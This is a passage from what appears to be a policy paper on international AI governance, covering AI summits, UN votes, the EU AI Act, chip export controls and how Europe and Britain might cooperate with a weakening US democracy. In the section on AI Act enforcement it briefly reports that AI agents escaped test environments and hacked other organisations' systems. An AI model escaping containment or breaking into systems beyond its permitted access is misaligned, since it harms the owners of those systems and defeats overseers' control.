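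| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 countries and other bodies | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and other bodies, including China | Wider access to AI, through voluntary projects | Yes | Yes |

The EU endorsed all four. In Seoul, a larger group of ministers also agreed to work out what level of danger in a model would be intolerable without further safeguards. The Paris declaration included little about such dangers, which was part of Britain's objection. Twycross (2025), a minister who had answered for the government in the House of Lords, explained in a letter that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions about national security.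 The United States instead wanted less regulation, as JD Vance made clear in his speech at the summit.

Backsliding is a poor explanation for this. Vance spoke three weeks after Trump took office, before most of the events that lowered America's V-Dem score, and a year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration was voluntary and promoted the spread of AI, which suited a government that wanted the world to use American systems. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

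Since 2025, the American administration has been selective about signing even non-binding AI texts. This record does not support the argument about weak constraints, which also implied that leaders who face few checks would sign sweeping AI declarations without much thought.

### The UN votes and the 66 withdrawals

American policy at the United Nations changed more sharply. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies that cannot bind governments: a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments would discuss how to manage it. The first dialogue was due in Geneva in July 2026.

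In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Most of America's European allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. In late 2025 the United States had also voted with Russia against a resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting a similar one the year before.

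Meyerrose and Nooruddin found that backsliding governments tend to oppose UN action that criticises particular countries. A panel that summarises research is not an obvious example of such action. The US vote seems more likely to reflect a policy preference that Trump's officials had announced well in advance.

The list of 66 bodies that Trump ordered the United States to leave in January 2026 is more mixed. None of them existed mainly to govern AI, but three worked on digital policy:

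- The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet and has issued statements on AI.
- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries to improve their cybersecurity.
- The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, in Helsinki, studies cyberattacks and disinformation, among other dangers.

The list in Trump's order also included UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which does some work on the digital economy. The order did not cover the OECD, whose AI principles many governments use, or the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards.

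Two other bodies on the list, the Venice Commission and International IDEA, fit the pattern that Meyerrose and Nooruddin describe. The Venice Commission is the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, which gives opinions on whether changes to a country's courts or elections meet democratic standards. International IDEA publishes assessments of democracy around the world. A government that wanted to avoid outside judgement of its institutions would have a reason to leave both. But the list also includes a committee on cotton, so it is weak evidence of any single motive.

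### Facial recognition at a banned march

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law so that police could ban Budapest Pride, an annual march for gay and transgender rights. The change also let them use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned event. Those people could be fined up to 200,000 forints, or about €500. Viktor Orbán's government defended the ban as a way to protect children.

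A month earlier, the AI Act had banned most live facial recognition by police in public places. The exceptions cover cases such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime, but not identifying people merely for attending a march.

The conflict is harder to prove than it seems, because the AI Act's ban covers only "real-time" identification. Hungarian police could send photographs to a forensic institute, which would compare them with official databases afterwards. The Act allows later identification only under certain conditions, including a link to a criminal offence, and attending a banned march is only a petty offence in Hungary. But those conditions are part of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which the EU has since postponed to help companies, and the postponement also delayed this limit on the police.

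Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, called on Hungary to let the march go ahead, and the Commission said it was examining whether the law complied with EU rules. The Commission did not open legal proceedings over facial recognition that year. More than 100,000 people marched in June despite the ban, and the police said afterwards they would not fine the marchers. The law was still in place when Péter Magyar's government took office in 2026.

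In this case, backsliding did affect a shared AI rule. Orbán's government gave the police a tool to use against its critics, even though a common European law was meant to restrict that tool, and the Commission was slow to respond. Neither nationalism nor a dispute over how to regulate companies explains why a government would want to identify its own citizens at a march.

### When one EU member can block AI policy

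Hungary could decline to apply the AI Act at home, but it could not have stopped the EU from adopting it. EU governments pass most laws on the single market by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, have to vote in favour. The European Parliament also has to agree.

| Decision | What member governments need | Can one member block it? |
|---|---|---|
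| Passing or amending the AI Act | Qualified majority | No |
| Joining the Framework Convention | Qualified majority | No |
| A common foreign-policy position or sanctions | Unanimity | Yes |
| The EU's long-term budget, including money for AI | Unanimity | Yes |
| An EU tax on digital services | Unanimity | Yes |
| Military AI and national security | Each country mostly decides for itself | There is usually no common decision to block |

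Countries can block a qualified majority on population grounds if there are at least four of them and they have more than 35% of the EU's people. The seven EU members on V-Dem's list of countries in democratic decline have about 24%, so they could not stop an AI law even if they all voted together. They also rarely agree on technology.

A single member state can disrupt AI cooperation most when the EU acts as a diplomatic bloc. It could block a common statement at the UN about a country's use of AI for surveillance, as Hungary did with one on human rights in Russia. It could also delay funding for European data centres while it bargained over another issue.

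National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission supervises the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Backsliding in one member country should therefore affect how its police use AI much more than how the EU oversees frontier models.

### American pressure and the Act's delays

The Trump administration has pressed the EU to weaken or postpone the AI Act. In spring 2025 its mission in Brussels objected to a draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU published the code that July anyway, and most leading American developers signed it, although Meta refused. In late August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

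In May 2026 member governments and the Parliament agreed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, as the Commission had proposed. The rules will now apply to uses such as hiring and policing from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but there were also strong reasons for it within Europe. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards for compliance were late. The delay also went through the EU's normal legislative process. It looks like an ordinary policy change, even though one of its side effects benefits governments like Orbán's.

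The duties on general-purpose models went ahead, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

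The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the escapes. The Framework Convention has a similar exemption, but it does not cover testing that could interfere with people's rights. A test that involves breaking into a stranger's computer might well fall outside it.

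The investigations could also show how Washington deals with a European measure that has little to do with free speech or protecting European companies. The same incidents worried the American government. If it shared information about them with the Commission, common fears would have outweighed the quarrel over regulation. If Trump threatened new tariffs without asking Congress, the dispute would start to resemble the one over Greenland.

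### Weak institutions or policy preference?

Most of the American record on AI treaties and forums reflects policy preference. The United States was reluctant to accept treaties long before 2025. The Senate refused to let it join the League of Nations after the First World War and rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. The country has never ratified the UN conventions on the law of the sea or the rights of the child. In 2012 a treaty on the rights of disabled people, modelled partly on American law, won 61 votes to 38 in the Senate, five short of the two-thirds it needed. In these cases, working checks on the president kept the country out.

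The United States ratifies Council of Europe treaties that it finds useful. It signed the Council's convention on cybercrime in 2001 and ratified it in 2006 because it helped American investigators obtain evidence abroad. An AI convention that exempts national security and mainly commits governments to restraining themselves is much less useful to the United States. Its ratification of such a convention would have been doubtful even if its V-Dem score had stayed at 0.75.

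Britain's record supports this reading. V-Dem's experts think that limits on the British executive remain strong, yet Britain has not ratified the treaty either and also refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. The EU is the only one of the three to have ratified the treaty, although seven of its members are on V-Dem's list. Its voting rules let it act without every member's agreement.

Weakened institutions explain more about what happens after a government accepts a rule. Hungary's parliament authorised facial recognition against marchers only a few weeks after the country became bound by the AI Act. The 66 US withdrawals included the main UN climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Trump ordered the exit without asking the Senate, just as George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without asking Congress. Foreign governments would have had reason to be careful about relying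 on an American signature in 2002, and they have rather more reason now that Congress has also let a president withhold money it had approved.

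## Chips, data centres and technology deals

The supply chain for advanced AI chips runs through at least five countries. American firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory that sits beside each processor, and Japanese firms supply many of a chip factory's other machines and chemicals.

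A government can block sales of a product on its own if it controls the only source. The Dutch ban on selling China ASML's most advanced machines works because no other company makes them. But most chipmaking equipment has more than one supplier, so China can buy it from whichever country has the loosest controls. If an American company stops selling China a machine for coating silicon wafers and a Japanese rival offers a similar one, the Chinese factory can switch suppliers after a delay of a few months, and the American company loses a customer.

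Chips can also reach restricted buyers at the manufacturing stage. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese customer that had ordered a matching design. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

Cloud services offer another way round the controls. A company in Shanghai can rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet without any chip entering China.

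### Joint controls, and a rule that divided the EU

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to join the equipment controls in January 2023. The three governments never published their agreement. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for more of ASML's machines that September. But almost half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024 went to China, mostly older models that the controls did not cover.

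The Dutch and Japanese agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China partly because they shared American worries about China's military. Washington also had leverage over them, as realists would expect. American law claims authority over many foreign-made machines that contain American technology, so Washington could have tried to block the sales itself. When it extended that claim in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had similar controls of their own.

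In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The rule set no national limit for 18 close partners, including Britain. It continued to block exports to China and other adversaries, and gave each remaining country a basic allowance of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with ways to qualify for more.

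Ten EU members were among the 18: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, faced limits. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The restricted group included Estonia and Czechia, which V-Dem then classed as liberal democracies, so the division did not follow democratic health. The American government that split the single market this way was subject to much stronger checks than today's.

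The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. But it did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, the law firm notes, companies were unsure which parts still applied, because some parts had restated older guidance. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have bought advanced chips without licences during this period, although Trump officials disputed that there had been any gap.

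### Charging for access to the Chinese market

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall within Biden's limits on sales to China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power by the measure that American export rules use.

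| Date | American policy on Nvidia's sales to China | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| Until April 2025 | H20 allowed | None |
| April 2025 | H20 stopped | None |
| July–August 2025 | H20 allowed again | 15% of revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 allowed, case by case | 25%, collected as a tariff |
| November 2026 | H200 licences still possible, but Nvidia has stopped shipping | None while sales are halted |

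The first payment raised legal problems under both the constitutional ban on taxing exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published any regulation setting out the 15% arrangement.

The H200 arrangement was more careful. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Formally, this was a tax on imports from Taiwan, but a critic could still call it an export tax because the chips entered the United States only to be sent on to China.

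Members of both parties objected. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, warned in August 2025 that the government should not have a financial incentive to license technology that would improve China's AI. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to let Congress block such sales, as it can with arms exports.

The administration argued that if Chinese developers could not buy American chips, they would buy Huawei's and build their software around them. It said that selling China chips that were not the most advanced would keep developers using American technology and help pay for Nvidia's research. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for the H200 sales for months. In January the administration also required outside testing of the chips and limited China's purchases to half the number sold to American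 customers.

China's own restrictions made both the hopes and the fears look exaggerated. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s, but required most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Beijing is rationing American chips to protect its own industry, so it is unlikely to let Chinese developers become dependent on them.

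Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped, without explaining why (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). A 25% tariff on that amount would bring in $600 million, about 0.05% of what the federal government collects in a quarter, so revenue alone is a poor explanation for the policy. Huang's lobbying, the argument about Huawei and Trump's wish for a trade truce with Xi Jinping are more plausible explanations.

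### Chips for the Gulf

After dropping the diffusion rule, the administration negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Under preliminary terms reported at the time, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the basic allowance the diffusion rule set for the whole period to 2027. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in America at least as large as its own. In November the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, subject to security and reporting requirements.

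The strategic case for this was that the Gulf states have money and energy, and could have turned to Huawei. The Biden administration had already supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment.

The Trump family also had private business ties to Emirati investors. *The New York Times* reported in September 2025 that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company part-owned by the Trump family, about two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and chairman of MGX and G42, had agreed to buy 49%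 of World Liberty for $500 million. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and World Liberty said the investment had nothing to do with chips.

The order of events fits both a trade of chips for favours and two separate deals with a very rich government. A committee with the power to demand documents could find out more. If one investigates after the new House meets in January, allies will learn what happened and whether Congress can still find this out.

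### How much do weak checks explain?

Weak checks on the president explain the payments better than they explain the sales. The Biden administration had let Nvidia sell the H20 to China without taking a share of the revenue, and the 2018 act gives any administration wide discretion over licences. A president facing a strong Congress could have allowed the H200 sales for the same strategic reasons, but would have found it much harder to impose the unpublished 15% charge.

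The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed the bureau's staff to speed up approvals. Political appointees are entitled to set priorities. It would be more troubling if staff had dropped a security objection to please him, but the report does not show that.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting chips, a subject within its own remit, but the Treasury and the National Security Council controlled the drafting. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" those two bodies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York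 think-tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside the bureau. *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (CBS News, 2026) reported divisions in the Cabinet over how to deal with American chips reaching China.

The rule has two main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H200s.
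- Suppliers need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files regular reports.

The rule controls the sale of the chip rather than its rental, which may help it survive a legal challenge because the department's power over remote access is doubtful. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department used the 2018 act to skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

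This episode fits poorly with the claim that weak checks lead to weaker security controls, because a small group around the president tightened the controls. But the timing suggests that checks still mattered. The rule appeared two weeks after Republicans lost Congress, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight of chip diversion. Officials may have acted partly because they expected Congress to question them.

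Xi may now try to get the rule softened. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions in Washington and saw Trump as their best option. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The deadline for extending their trade truce is 10 January. If Trump gave up the rule to save the truce, the Dutch and Japanese would have another reason to doubt the value of their own controls.

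### A technology deal that depended on food rules

The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The non-binding memorandum covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and included continued work between AISI and CAISI. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure.

By December Washington had suspended the talks. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) attributes the breakdown to disagreements over Britain's online safety rules, its limits on American farm products and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search, social media and marketplace companies. None of these disputes has much to do with whether two governments can develop AI standards together.

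The memorandum was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on a wider trade agreement, so suspending it did not break a promise. Backsliding is therefore a poor explanation for the suspension. The US government used AI as an incentive in a trade negotiation, as a government with a well-functioning legislature might have done, and both sides had agreed to a text that allowed this.

Talks resumed in February 2026, but by late October the deal had been only partly revived, and Britain's digital tax and online safety remained unresolved. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Andy Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss Britain's tax, reportedly with a view to replacing it once there is a global alternative. Some companies, including OpenAI, have also abandoned some of their pledges.

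Other cooperation went ahead during the dispute. In September 2026 the two defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)), and the two governments prepared agreements combining AI, computing and fusion research (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026)). Washington seems to have held back what Britain wanted most while continuing work useful to both countries' militaries and laboratories.

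### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main multilateral project on chips is Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration at the start. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February. By late June it had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a statement on AI opportunity, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, described it as a flexible partnership built around projects such as an AI logistics platform in Panama.

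Chatham House, a London think-tank, points out that Pax Silica presents cooperation as a matter of shared interests rather than democratic solidarity. Its members include Qatar and the UAE, which V-Dem classes as closed autocracies. Some scholars think such a coalition could be stronger than one based on values, though Chatham House expects an uncomfortable transition.

Membership has not guaranteed access to chips. Singapore was a founding signatory, but eleven months later the November rule listed it among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Washington may be right about the risk, because American officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing Nvidia chips to China. But the rule also favours American-owned data centres in Singapore over local ones. A partner that joined for its own interests will probably stay as long as the benefits outweigh such drawbacks,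 but it has little other reason to stay.

### A prosecutor's email account

Europeans depend on American suppliers throughout the AI industry. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026), in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, found that nearly every AI infrastructure project in the EU uses Nvidia hardware and that American investors provide the largest share of foreign investment in the EU's new data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group, while European providers have about 15%.

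This dependence came to feel dangerous after Trump imposed sanctions in February 2025 on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Many European politicians concluded that the White House could cut off a European institution's access to its software.

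Microsoft gave a narrower account. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. It is therefore unclear whether the company or the court made the final decision. Either way, the official lost his account because of an American order, while the court as a whole kept its service. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source product.

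The case concerns checks on presidential power as well as dependence. The House had passed a bill to sanction the court, but Senate Democrats blocked it on 28 January 2025. Nine days later, Trump imposed sanctions by executive order, using emergency powers that Congress had granted in 1977. A European ministry would therefore have been exposed under earlier presidents too, but it had less reason to worry when presidents did not use these powers against officials of a court that most of America's allies support.

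The June 2026 order that cut off access to Anthropic's best models gave Europeans a second example. This one covered hospitals and companies as well as an individual under sanctions. Blablová and colleagues call the United States both Europe's main AI partner and its largest potential strategic vulnerability.

### What Europe and Britain are building

The EU has chosen 19 sites for "AI Factories", public supercomputers with support for companies and researchers. It also plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, backed by a €20 billion fund. All five together would hold about as many chips as the UAE hoped to import in one year. The EU's most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Critics cited by Blablová and colleagues doubt that the public computing power will be enough or arrive in time. Most of the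 capacity is in a few western member states.

Britain opened Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, in Bristol in July 2025. The government plans to expand Britain's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030 and has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies.

These projects offer more protection against losing existing computing power than against being refused new chips. An American order could cut off a rented cloud service within hours, but it could not remove chips from a building in Bristol. It could still stop Britain from buying the next generation of chips, and a supercomputer with five-year-old chips is of limited use for frontier AI. Owning chips also does not provide a frontier model. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, concentrates on securing guaranteed access to foreign models because a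 successful European project to build one would cost so much.

Britain and the EU are also considering closer cooperation on technology. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then Britain's business secretary, suggested that they explore a technology partnership like the one Britain had signed with the United States (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). By November there were proposals for a digital partnership covering AI and cybersecurity, which industry groups welcomed (Shepherd, 2026, *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*). The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides used to discuss chips and AI, is no longer active, but the Commission said in April that it was negotiating a new dialogue to replace it.

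## How to cooperate with a partner whose democracy is weakening

Britain and the EU are building more computing power of their own, but they will probably need American chips and models for years. They therefore have to decide how to deal with an American government that faces fewer checks than it used to. They could reserve their closest cooperation for healthy democracies, which might mean excluding the United States. They could bypass Washington by working with other middle powers. Or they could keep working with Washington under agreements that would remain effective even if Congress, the courts and the press failed to make the president honor them.

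### A coalition limited to democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The entente's members would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from adversaries. They would use their lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them.

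The main argument for such a coalition is that AI could make dictatorship much harder to escape. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei points out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders and that people sometimes refuse, whereas AI systems might not. Anthropic has also argued that the leaders in AI will help write the rules for it, and that this responsibility should rest with elected governments. Anthropic would benefit if the coalition held back its Chinese competitors, but the argument still deserves an answer.

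Physicist Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Tegmark thought a race to build uncontrollable AI would have no winner. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objected that a pathogen designed with AI would not spare countries outside the coalition. Ryan also doubted that a closed group could see what was happening elsewhere, or that countries that had no part in writing its rules would accept them.

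Amodei has since changed the proposal in two ways. In the January essay he still wanted a coalition, but warned that AI tools need so few operators that a democratic government could use them against its own people, and that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding. He ruled out using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) made coordination among democracies one step in a plan that also included placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) named China as the country to approach, but proposed keeping export controls on it.

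### If the leading member fails the test

In June 2026, Amodei and other technology executives proposed an American-led AI coalition at the G7 summit in Evian. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States should lead it, according to Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO and Tech Executives Call for US AI Coalition*. Days earlier, Washington had barred all foreigners, including Canadians, from Anthropic's newest models.

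A coalition of democracies would need a rule for membership. If it admitted only the countries that V-Dem classed as liberal democracies in 2025, it would exclude the United States and Britain, and with them most of the world's leading AI companies, but could admit Italy despite its lower score. If it also admitted electoral democracies, the United States and Britain would qualify, but so would every EU member on V-Dem's list of declining countries that is still a democracy, so the rule would hardly constrain anyone.

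Enforcing the membership rule would be even harder, because the other members would depend on American chips and models and would be reluctant to expel the United States even if the rule required it. NATO kept Greece as a member under the colonels' dictatorship for similar reasons. An American government that had clearly failed the test but was allowed to stay could cite its membership as proof that it was democratic.

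A better rule might attach conditions to what members share rather than to membership. A government that used AI to search its opponents' private messages could lose access to the coalition's hacking tools but still take part in its safety testing. The other members would need to decide this by majority vote, because under a unanimity rule one friendly government could protect the offender, as happened with Hungary in the EU. They would also need to learn about the abuse, and a company might know first. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance became public only because the company refused.

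### Middle powers acting together

William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes Carney's call for coalitions built one issue at a time, with partners who share enough common ground. Middle powers have useful strengths to contribute to a coalition on AI. Britain has AISI's testers, the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need, and the EU can fine companies that break its rules. They could also divide the work, with one country testing whether models can hack and another testing whether they can help with biological weapons.

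Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Britain's G20 presidency, which begins after the Miami summit, gives it an opportunity to do so. At the United Nations in September, Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global standards on frontier AI. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

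On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, named after the city where Britain will host the G20 in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

- People can control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
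- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer is middle-power coordination, since Britain can start on it without American permission. The compact is not, because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia.

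The main objection is that the leading models and chips are American or Chinese. A group of middle powers can agree on an excellent test and still have no unreleased model to use it on. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby says Europe will have to follow the American lead. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails through the G20, but only if the United States and China take part. Middle powers also find it hard to stay united. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in late June after France initially opposed it. Brookings sees alignment with Washington as the default until middle powers build something of their own.

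The usual argument is that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that several together can keep some freedom to choose. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and use AI to serve its own interests. If every country did this separately, they would waste money building the same things. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* seeks guaranteed access to foreign models, which a group could also negotiate better than one country could. But a company's guarantee offers little protection if its government can override it at short notice.

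The United States also has something to lose, namely foreign customers for its AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that experts saw erratic export controls as an obstacle to selling American AI abroad, and that Chinese models need only be useful and available to win customers. A European hospital that switched to a Chinese model, however, would depend on a closed autocracy instead of a weakened democracy.

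Coordination among middle powers is more useful as insurance than as a way to control frontier AI. It can give Britain and the EU more testers and suppliers, but they will still need agreements with Washington.

### Keeping technical staff in touch

AISI and CAISI could agree in writing which findings their staff may exchange without asking ministers, name a contact for each kind of test, and hold a regular call regardless of other disputes between their governments. This would protect their work from quarrels over tariffs or Greenland. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes global coordination on AI as close to impossible at present and recommends that governments and companies prepare for a crisis that might change this. The preparations it discusses include back-channels and networks of experts.

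Ministers should approve such contacts at the start, because officials who kept a channel secret from an elected government would themselves be evading democratic control. The weakness of this approach is that ministers can also end the contacts, as Putin ended nuclear inspections.

### Contracts between companies and foreign testers

A foreign tester can also deal directly with the company that owns a model. AISI now relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). A contract could, for example, require a company to give AISI each new model 30 days before release, along with a version without safeguards, and to let AISI publish a summary of its findings.

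The European Commission has already tried dealing directly with companies. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that the Commission was discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic and already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Contracts help when the partner's own testing agency has lost its experts or stopped sharing results, because the foreign tester can examine the model for itself. They help much less if the partner's government forbids the company to give the tester access. A court is unlikely to make an American company break American export law, and AISI would not learn from compensation whether the model was dangerous. The White House's request in September 2026 that companies let American agencies test first had no legal force, but it put AISI's access in doubt.

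Amodei wants evaluators inside companies, where they would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside AI labs. But evaluators may not be free to report what they see. In the transcript he published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the MP Liam Byrne says that Anthropic had recently redacted much of one evaluator's evidence. A contract should settle in advance which governments may read the unredacted evidence.

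### Putting commitments into law

Congress could protect cooperation from a change of mind in the White House. It could pass a law that:

1. requires CAISI to share certain results with named partners,
2. funds the work for several years,
3. lets the executive withhold a result only for reasons the law lists, and
4. makes it tell Congress each time it does so.

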